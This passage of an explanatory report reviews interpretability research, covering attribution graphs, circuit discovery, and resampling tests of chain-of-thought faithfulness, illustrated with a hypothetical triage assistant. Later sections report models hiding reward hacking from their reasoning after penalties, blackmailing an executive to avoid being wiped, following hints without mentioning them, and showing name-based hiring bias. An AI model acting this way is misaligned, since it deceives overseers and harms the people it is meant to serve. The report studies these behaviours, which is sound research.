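Several groups have tried to extend the graphs beyond one token. *GraphGhost* (2025) traces an answer back to the earlier tokens that contributed to it. If the model wrote any of those tokens, it traces them back in the same way, until it reaches the question. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, this linked the answer 14 to the numbers that led to it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and uses the graphs' properties to detect wrong steps. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens and combines the results into a graph for each sentence.

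*Turn-Averaged SAEs* makes the graph smaller by using features averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. It tests them on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Averaging suits questions such as which earlier message influenced a reply, but it loses the order of events within a turn. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces the score of a linear probe for a concept instead of a token's logit. For a triage assistant that writes paragraphs, an engineer could fit a probe for "advises staying at home" and trace its score, whatever words the assistant used. The graph would then depend on how well the probe detected that advice.

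Labelling by hand also takes too long to repeat for thousands of messages. *ADAG* (2026) automates it by grouping features by their inputs and effects and having a language model describe each group. This makes it practical to label more graphs, but the descriptions need the same tests as human labels.

Model size is also an obstacle. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues' software handled models of up to 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company like Anthropic can train a transcoder for a larger model, but doing so would be expensive for a hospital. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for even a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

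Even with unlimited computing power, each graph would describe only one input. The joint report calls the graphs "execution traces" because they can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs from many inputs into one account of how a model performs a task. A hospital could trace every "home" answer in its log and still not know which steps the assistant would take for the next patient with chest pain.

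## Whether circuit explanations are stable and cover errors

An attribution graph explains one token of one run. Circuit discovery aims more broadly to find the parts of a network that carry out a whole task, whatever the prompt. If engineers knew the circuit that the triage assistant uses to recognise an emergency, they might be able to predict its answer to the next patient. For that to work, another engineer looking for the circuit would have to find roughly the same one, and the circuit would have to account for the assistant's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

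### Finding a circuit

Researchers first draw the network as a graph. The nodes are its attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 156 nodes, and 32,491 edges if each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. A circuit is a small part of this graph that supposedly causes a particular behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes software for working with circuits, divides the process into discovering a circuit, evaluating it, and using it to change the model.

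To evaluate a circuit, researchers leave it intact and ablate the rest of the model by setting the other activations to zero, to their average over many prompts, or to their values on a different prompt. If the output stays close to the full model's, they call the circuit faithful. This is a weaker sense of the word than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, because it concerns only outputs, not internal steps.

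The standard test task is indirect object identification. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Nine of the heads, in three groups, detect that "John" has already appeared. According to Bau Lab's teaching page *Circuit Discovery*, four S-inhibition heads then carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". Three name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, while two negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to.

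The other eight are backup name movers. They do little until researchers ablate the main name movers, and then they take over. An engineer who saw the answer barely change after this ablation could wrongly conclude that the main name movers had no role in producing it.

### Two sufficient pathways

Backup heads are inactive until something else fails, but a network can also have two active pathways, either of which is enough to produce the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the simplest case, adapted here to triage. Suppose heads A and B each switch on whenever a message mentions chest pain, and the assistant answers "emergency" if at least one is on. An engineer tests four possible circuits by switching off the heads outside each one.

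| Circuit | Chest pain | No chest pain | No chest pain, A forced on | No chest pain, B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full network | emergency | home | emergency | emergency |
| A and B | emergency | home | emergency | emergency |
| A only | emergency | home | emergency | home |
| B only | emergency | home | home | emergency |
| neither | home | home | home | home |

On ordinary messages, three of the circuits match the full network perfectly: A alone, B alone, and the two together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair, which is the correct answer, and leaves no way to choose between A and B, because the two heads are interchangeable. Forcing each head on in turn distinguishes the three circuits. With A forced on, the full network and the circuit containing only A output "emergency", but the circuit containing only B outputs "home". With B forced on, the two single-head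 circuits swap outputs, so only the pair matches the full network in both tests.

If an engineer settled on circuit A and deleted head A to change the assistant's behaviour, the behaviour would stay the same because B would still produce it. The engineer in this example knows which heads to force on, but finding the right interventions is an open problem in a large network, where two pathways may duplicate each other only for some inputs.

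### Why a large network can have many circuits

Real language models also have alternative circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that picks the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined distinct edges. Each circuit picked the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged about 930 edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

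They explain this with a counting argument. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the gap between the two names' logits on each test prompt. A circuit's effect on a prompt is then the sum of its edges' contributions, and different sets of edges can have nearly the same sum. To show that some must, divide the range of possible sums on each prompt into K intervals of width δ. With N prompts there are Kᴺ combinations of intervals. If E is the number of edges in the network and s the number in a circuit, two circuits must fall into the same combination whenever

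C(E, s) > Kᴺ

where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s edges from E. The effects of those two circuits then differ by at most δ on every prompt, which is too little to change the answer if the model prefers one name by a wide enough margin.

GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁹³⁷ possible circuits of 1,000 edges. If a circuit's result on each of 600 prompts is placed in one of 1,000 intervals, there are 10¹⁸⁰⁰ possible combinations of results, so many circuits must share the same combination.

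The counting argument shows only that two circuits behave like each other. The proof assumes separately that they also behave like the full model, and it treats the network as linear. The two circuits could also be nearly identical unless the number of circuits is even larger. Guaranteeing that they share less than 10% of their edges reduces the number of prompts the calculation covers from 600 to fewer than 30. The argument makes alternative circuits unsurprising, but the evidence that they exist comes from the searches.

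The two circuits with 4.1% of their edges in common share 64% of their nodes, so they differ mainly in how they connect the same heads and MLPs. With another search method, the lowest overlap was 6% among circuits that only had to produce the right name, and 34% among circuits trained to match the model's whole output distribution. Requiring a closer match to the model therefore seems to rule out many alternative circuits.

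Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of just three edges that picks the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP and a single attention head to the output. That head is one of Wang and colleagues' two negative name movers, which lower the logits of names. The circuit may work because "John" appears twice, so the head lowers its logit more than that of "Mary", although Chen and colleagues don't test this. If so, the circuit's method bears little resemblance to the full model's. Removing any one of the circuit's edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%.

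### Every subset of twelve neurons

Interventions on small groups of neurons raise similar questions. When Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether removing others would have the same effect.

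Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this on three smaller models with two-step questions. One was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the values they take when the question asks only for the main character. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

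| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did so | Fewest neurons needed for *The Lion King* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 |

Replacing 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer, so the selected groups mattered more than random ones. However, they were rarely the smallest groups that would work, and often not the only ones. Separate subsets were more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 on which it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test. If it holds, the triage assistant's decisions would have the most competing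 explanations when its top answers score closely.

In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that appeared to help the model name capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's performance depended on these activations, but there was no evidence that they contained information about a particular city. A hospital could similarly conclude that neurons represent chest pain when they don't, unless its engineers also substituted values from patients without chest pain.

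### How much depends on the analyst

Different circuits might still support the same general description of a model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this by turning circuits into short statements of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The study used GPT-2 small and the task with the two names, and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the quantity that the search tries to preserve
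- the method of ablation
- the altered prompts that supply replacement activations
- the metric for evaluating the circuit
- the threshold that determines its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed that selects the prompts

Every option came from published software. Mahale planned 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a statement about which layers contribute most and how widely the computation is spread.

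| Statement | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| early layers, distributed | 0.4109 | 0.1688 |
| late layers, sparse | 0.2848 | 0.0811 |
| late layers, moderate | 0.0869 | 0.0076 |
| late layers, distributed | 0.0647 | 0.0042 |
| early layers, sparse | 0.0631 | 0.0040 |
| middle layers, moderate | 0.0374 | 0.0014 |
| middle layers, sparse | 0.0356 | 0.0013 |
| middle layers, distributed | 0.0119 | 0.0001 |
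| early layers, moderate | 0.0048 | 0.0000 |

If two analysts each pick a combination at random, the chance that both get a particular statement is the square of that statement's share of the combinations. These squares add up to 0.2685, so the chance that the analysts get different statements is 1 − 0.2685, or 73.15%. Mahale gets 73.2% by excluding comparisons of a combination with itself. The two most common statements contradict each other, since one attributes the behaviour to early layers and the other to late layers.

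Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether such a statement is fit to file. The analyst lists all the defensible combinations of choices, and the most common statement must account for at least 1 − α of the results, where α is the tolerated rate of disagreement. Even if α were 20%, the most common statement would need 80% of the results, and here it has 41.1%. An advantage of the rule is that a regulator does not have to decide which method is right. But the analyst chooses which combinations to list, and could pass by listing only a few similar ones.

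Agreeing on one choice in advance still leaves a high flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose statements differ. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered the rate the most, but only to 59.4%. Fixing the random seed made almost no difference.

The 73.2% figure probably overstates how often two careful analysts would disagree. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and 18% of all pairs combine a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one. The circuits in such a pair can share at most 0.1% of their edges, and their two statements will differ about size. This helps explain why the median pair shared only 4% of its edges. The smallest circuits chose the right name only about half the time, no better than chance, so an analyst who checked their accuracy would presumably reject them.

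When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, the statements differed 27.1% of the time. This is the better figure, but it is still high for a document a regulator would rely on. At 5,000 edges or more, every circuit produced the same statement, but so did random sets of edges. The agreement is therefore little evidence about the model, and restricting the analysis to very large circuits doesn't solve the problem.

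In Mahale's study, circuits gave more stable statements than random sets of edges did. Among circuits of equal size, the full statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random sets. The study covers one small model and one task, and nobody knows whether larger models would give more or less stable statements.

Circuits can be stable if the method stays the same. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three searches on each of four models, using different samples of prompts, with an overlap of 0.8 to 1 between the resulting circuits. A hospital that fixed its method could therefore get repeatable results, but this wouldn't show that it had chosen the right method.

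The wording of prompts can change the circuit found, even with a fixed method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. They sorted the prompts by sentence pattern and found two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Their improved scoring method made circuits more stable when they drew new prompts with the same pattern, but it couldn't remove the difference between patterns. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. For a triage assistant, this seems a more serious problem than the choice of software, because a hospital can't standardise how patients phrase things the way it can standardise its software.

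### Circuits that leave out the errors

Even if the engineers agree on a circuit that gives the same answers as the assistant in 99% of cases, it may not help explain why the assistant told a man with a heart attack to stay at home, because that answer may be among the other 1%.

GPT-2 small chose the wrong one of the two names on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. A rule that always gave the correct name would therefore match the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. The table shows their results when they replaced the activations outside each circuit with averages.

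| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, which removes edges one by one | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, which scores edges by gradients | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep | 98.3% | 11.4% |

By the usual measure, Wang and colleagues' circuit preserves 95.6% of the model's average preference for the correct name. But it picks the right name on 85% of the prompts where the model picks the wrong one, which means it leaves out most of what makes the model fail. The three automated methods were designed to match the model's full output distribution, including on the prompts it gets wrong, so the problem isn't simply that they were designed to reproduce correct answers.

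This matters most when harm is at stake, because harm usually comes from the errors. If a triage circuit outputs "emergency" for the man the assistant sent home, an engineer can't use it to find out what went wrong. It could even falsely reassure anyone who inspected it, because they would see a sensible procedure for recognising heart attacks.

Zhang and colleagues then expanded Wang and colleagues' circuit by adding 63 outputs from omitted heads at particular positions in the sentence. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. It reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on the correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4% with the same drop in agreement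 on correct answers, so the omitted heads contributed more than a general shift towards the wrong name.

In one error, GPT-2 small completed "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". Some of the omitted heads pass on information about the object, here the bone. This changes the signal that normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name, so they copy "Courtney". When Zhang and colleagues gave those heads the information they would have received had the object been a snack, the circuit gave the correct name again on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors it had newly reproduced. They don't know which property of the object is responsible. Wang and colleagues' circuit has no heads for reading the object, presumably because a correct answer doesn't depend on it. In a triage assistant, the equivalent might be a detail such as the gym, which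 a circuit built from correct answers could easily omit.

### Where the gap shrinks

How well a circuit reproduces a model's correct answers compared with its errors depends on the task and the method. On the two-name task, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 51.4% of the errors when the replacement activations came from other prompts instead of averages. In a second task, a small model had to predict the next argument name in a program's documentation, and got about 35% of the prompts wrong. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of those errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

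A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. Changing the ablation method for a hand-built circuit on the programming task narrowed the gap from 41.3 percentage points to 8.2, mainly because agreement on the correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

Some of the gap arises because the model tends to choose wrong answers by a narrow margin, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers chosen by equally narrow margins. For Llama 3.1 8B on hard multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80% of all correct answers, 54.9% of the errors, and only 46.7% of the correct answers with equally narrow margins. On that test, the errors were no harder to reproduce than comparable correct answers. On the two-name task, a gap remained with every circuit and ablation method.

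When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

They recommend reporting the two agreement rates separately, and a hospital could ask for this before accepting a circuit as an explanation. However, the test needs many errors, and Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks on which the models had made only five and seven errors. If a hospital had 20 known cases of wrong advice and a circuit reproduced 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the circuit's agreement on errors would run from about 51% to 91%.

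## Written reasoning and how resampling tests it

Finding a circuit takes specialists and a lot of computing, but many recent models write a chain of thought before every answer. In this text the model works through the problem, and the result looks like an explanation. For the man with the heart attack, it might read: "The pain began after a session at the gym. This sounds like a pulled muscle. Rest should help." A doctor could see what was wrong with this in a few seconds.

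The written reasoning affects the answer, because once "pulled muscle" is part of the input, "home" becomes more likely. But it can still be unfaithful, by leaving out something that influenced the answer or by including reasons that made no difference.

### Causes that the text leaves out

Researchers test whether a chain of thought omits causes of a model's answer by adding a known influence to the prompt. For example, they ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that a professor favours answer B. If the hint changes the answer to B and the chain of thought never mentions the professor, it has omitted a cause. Turpin and colleagues used such tests in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues used them on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that both studies found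 that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it.

Hints can have a large effect. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, 100 anecdotes in which most online readers thought the author had behaved badly. The model sided with the author in 37% of cases, and in 95% when the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong.

A hint test tests only for the cause the researchers planted. Even if the triage assistant always mentioned a professor's opinion, its reasoning could leave out the effect of a patient's spelling.

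### Text written after the answer has settled

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for reasoning that comes too late to change the answer. They cut a chain of thought before the first sentence and after each sentence, added the marker that ends the reasoning, and made the model answer immediately. On average over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

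The average combines very different results across tasks. The model's answer hardly ever changed when it had to choose a software tool, but it changed about half the time on multiple-choice questions. The later text also had some value, because stopping the model once its answer seemed stable lowered accuracy by 2%, though it saved about 500 tokens per question.

The method also does not fully support the claim that models "decide early". For multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable answer at each point. If the reasoning raised the probability of "home" from 40% to 95%, and "home" was the most probable answer throughout, their record would show no change.

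Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* by tracking the probabilities of all the answers as the text grows. They studied sixteen models on four sets of questions and found that these probabilities often changed differently in texts that ended with the same answer. In some texts the right answer was the most probable throughout, while in others it became the most probable only late or fell behind another answer for a while. They also measured how far into the text one answer's probability rose above 80% and stayed there. This point varied twice as much between texts by the same model on the same task as it did between models. A single chain of thought is therefore weak evidence about how a model usually reaches an answer.

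They use a separate category, "stochastic miss", for wrong answers given when the right one was still the most probable at the end of the reasoning. The original triage example would fit it, since "emergency" had a probability of 66.5% when the sampler drew "home". An assistant that writes out its reasoning could make this kind of error after perfectly sensible reasoning.

### Training that hides shortcuts

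Training can make a chain of thought less informative. Models sometimes learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training through a shortcut the developers did not intend, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. If a model's reasoning openly describes the shortcut, penalising that reasoning seems natural.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that did this. The run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

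Suppose the model hacked 100 times in some period at the start, and that hacks later rose to 126, in proportion to the signs of hacking. The hacks it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that the model was hacking less.

In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the process that scored the model, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

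The same thing could happen at a hospital. If the supplier penalised the triage assistant for writing that the emergency department was busy, the assistant might stop mentioning this even though it still affected the advice.

### Restarting the reasoning

Resampling measures how much a sentence in the chain of thought affected the answer, without planting a hint. An engineer keeps the text up to a chosen point, lets the model continue from there many times with new random numbers, and counts how often each answer appears. The engineer then repeats this with the next sentence included and compares the counts. Unlike the test that forces an immediate answer, resampling lets the model finish its reasoning each time.

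The next table shows invented results for a triage assistant that reasons before it answers.

| Text so far | Chance of "home" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| patient's message only | 9% | |
| + "The patient reports chest pain." | 9% | 0 |
| + "The pain began after a session at the gym." | 14% | +5 |
| + "This sounds like a pulled muscle." | 71% | +57 |
| + "Rest should help." | 95% | +24 |
| + "home" | 100% | +5 |

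Du and colleagues call the change a step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning, which trains programs with rewards:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of a given outcome when the model continues from text s, and Q(s, a) is the same chance after adding step a to s. The outcome can be the correct answer or the answer this run gave. The second is the right choice for explaining an error, and Du and colleagues use it for most of their analysis.

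Q(s, a) equals V for the longer text, so the advantages of all the steps add up to the total change in V, here from 9% to 100%. Unlike Shapley values, this method doesn't require choosing how to represent a missing sentence, because the model generates its own replacement.

In this example, more than half of the 91 points come from the sentence about a pulled muscle. That sentence arose partly by chance during sampling, and most other runs would have continued differently. The family learns more about the run from this finding than from the random number 0.93, because the finding identifies a medical misjudgement and where it happened.

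### From 52% to 94%

Du and colleagues give a real example from a competition geometry problem. The model's reasoning contained two similar sentences, 85 steps apart. The first was about a possible error in the model's setup of the problem, and it did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct. The second was about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. It led the model to find a wrong sign in the coordinates and raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%.

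Each of these percentages comes from 50 continuations, so they correspond to about 26 and 47 runs. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 50 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 50) ≈ 0.078

The 95% confidence interval for the 42-point rise therefore runs from about 27 to 57 points. A rise of more than five standard errors is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in a text with hundreds of steps. Its exact size is much less certain, and estimates tend to be too high for steps chosen because their effects looked large.

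Smaller effects are harder to detect. With 50 continuations on each side and a chance near 50%, a difference must be about 28 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 392 continuations at each step. The 5-point rise after the gym sentence would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

Du and colleagues address this by assuming that the chance stays constant between occasional jumps, which lets them pool neighbouring steps. A stretch of 25 steps with no jump provides 1,250 continuations, enough to detect a 10-point jump. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the chance by more than 10 points.

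The assumption is only roughly true. Between 10.6% and 15.2% of the stretches assumed to be level showed a trend, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. In simulations where the probability rose steadily over five steps, the method attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time. In their real data, Du and colleagues found signs of such gradual rises in at most 13% of texts.

### When reasoning makes a difference

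When Qwen3-1.7B answered mathematics problems with its longer "thinking" mode switched off, only about 2% of steps were consequential. When the final answer was right, these were most often steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work. When it was wrong, they were most often the steps that stated the final answer, which suggests that many errors appeared only at the end. A doctor could therefore find a model's written reasoning sound even though its final advice was dangerous.

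Du and colleagues also applied the method to the anecdotes. At least one reasoning step was consequential in 58% of the answers without the suggestion but only 15% with it, because the suggestion had mostly fixed the answer before the reasoning began. In those cases, even a sentence that mentioned the suggestion made no measurable difference, so a chain of thought could pass a hint test without having influenced the answer.

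A step can be necessary and still have an advantage of zero. In the triage table, "The patient reports chest pain" has no advantage, perhaps because nearly every continuation would include that fact. If the model had written that there was no chest pain, the answer might have been very different. Du and colleagues make the same point about a logic problem that a strong model always solves. Each intermediate result is necessary, but none has any advantage, because the model would reach it again from any starting point.

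They seem to forget this when they interpret another result. With thinking switched on, the share of answers for which success was likely from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But a high chance at the start means only that the model will probably succeed if it goes on reasoning, and it may still need all of that reasoning.

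### Ideas that come back

Macar and colleagues use a different measure, called importance. They resample from the point just before a sentence and keep the continuations whose next sentence has a different meaning. Software compares the meanings, and the less similar half counts as different. Importance is the KL divergence between the answers without the original sentence, p′, and the answers with it, p:

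importance = Σₐ p′(a) · ln( p′(a) / p(a) )

Suppose that with the pulled-muscle sentence the assistant gives "emergency" 15% of the time, "clinic" 14% and "home" 71%, and without it 60%, 32% and 8%. The importance is then

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.15) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.14) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.71) ≈ 0.92

Unlike advantage, importance covers all the answers at once, but it doesn't show whether a sentence made a particular answer more or less likely. Du and colleagues object that importance can also be high because of shifts among answers that are irrelevant to the question being studied.

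Both measures can underestimate the importance of an idea that the model repeats. If the engineer removes "This sounds like a pulled muscle" and the model writes "The pain is probably muscular" two sentences later, the answers hardly change, so the idea looks unimportant even though it may have been decisive.

Macar and colleagues therefore keep removing a sentence's idea when it reappears. After each resampling, they find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original and, if it is close enough, resample again from that point. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its idea survives. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

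### Self-preservation and blackmail

They applied these measures to a test scenario that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model plays Alex, an assistant that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that the firm's new technology chief is having an affair and will wipe Alex at five o'clock. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like an obvious motive.

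Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought that had ended in blackmail from each of four models, including DeepSeek-R1, and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove in all four models, and the idea disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing it barely changed the outcomes, with a recalculated importance between about 0.001 and 0.003. In a choice between two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 would correspond to a shift of about 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing the technology chief to threaten him, mattered more. In the original scores, before recalculation, all kinds of sentence had seemed about equally important.

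The result suggests that statements about survival in these texts are mostly rationalisations. It doesn't show that self-preservation played no part, because removing a sentence about survival leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, and the network could still respond to them without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues present the result as a null finding rather than proof. A monitor that looked only for talk of survival would be relying on sentences that had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail anyone.

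### Handwritten edits

A simpler way to test a chain of thought is to insert a sentence and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues used edits of this kind in 2023. An unchanged answer does not necessarily mean that the model's written reasoning has no effect on its answer.

Macar and colleagues found that such edits can make the text seem less influential than it is. They inserted sentences that might discourage a model from blackmail or from reporting the technology chief's affair to others, which they call whistleblowing. These included sentences such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or a different run of the same model. For comparison, they resampled at the chosen point until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

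The first three kinds of sentence had little effect on the final decisions. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The table shows what happened immediately after the insertion. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
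|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| same model, other run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The models ignored resampled sentences less often than handwritten ones. But in the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones. Since the handwritten sentences hardly affected the final decisions, the models must often have returned to their original plans later.

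A sentence has the same effect in the same place whoever wrote it, so the difference must come from its wording and how well it fits what came before. If an engineer inserted "But is that safe?" into the triage assistant's reasoning and saw no change, the result would apply only to that sentence and would not show that the assistant's reasoning has no effect.

### How an unmentioned hint works

Resampling can also show how a hint affects an answer when the written reasoning never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized model, questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They had the model answer each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of that wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked a chain of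 thought that followed the hint without mentioning it.

They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of that chain of thought, and sampled 100 answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the rise. The effect persisted without the hint because the hint had already shaped the reasoning the model was given.

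Some rise was inevitable, since every chosen text ended in the hinted answer, but the rise was gradual. If the model had settled on the professor's answer and then invented one false argument for it, the chance would probably have jumped at that argument. Macar and colleagues call the process "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly influences many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the model often begins to reconsider with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

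The hint worked in these cases, but Macar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than 80% of hints don't change the answer. When a hint does change it, a reader may not find a lie in the written reasoning. If a note about a crowded emergency department in the triage assistant's instructions worked the same way, each sentence of the reasoning could be defensible, but the text as a whole would lean towards keeping patients away.

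### Names on résumés

The same approach can trace bias in hiring decisions. Language models sometimes judge the same résumé differently when the name on it changes, but their reasoning almost never mentions ethnicity or gender. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé appeared under four names, stereotypically those of a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man.

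They selected eight prompts on which the model's answers varied, with 46.3% favouring an interview on average. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 chains of thought and continued each chain once from every sentence. A single continuation provides almost no information about a sentence's effect, so they sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 groups by meaning and averaged the effects within each group.

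Sentences calling the candidate overqualified strongly reduced the chance of an interview, and sentences about skills irrelevant to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did too. Counting which sentences occur together with a rejection would not have revealed these effects. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, but it had almost no effect of its own because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

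They then compared the names of Black women with those of White men. Sentences that were more common for the Black women tended to raise the chance of an interview, and those more common for the White men tended to lower it. The correlation was weak (0.25) but unlikely to be due to chance. A separate analysis attributed, on average, 77.5% of the names' effect to which sentences appeared in the reasoning, but the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

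Much of the bias therefore seems to have passed through readable text. But nobody could have found it by reading one chain of thought, because calling a candidate overqualified is normal. The bias was in how often the model did so for different people. A hospital checking whether its assistant takes women's chest pain less seriously would likewise have to compare many texts, perhaps by counting how often the assistant attributes women's and men's pain to anxiety.

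### Can a reader find the important steps?

Resampling would be unnecessary if people or other models could identify the important steps by reading. Du and colleagues tested this with four language models as judges, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Each judge read a chain of thought and rated every step's advantage from −1 to 1. The researchers also trained versions of the same models, called critics, for this task.

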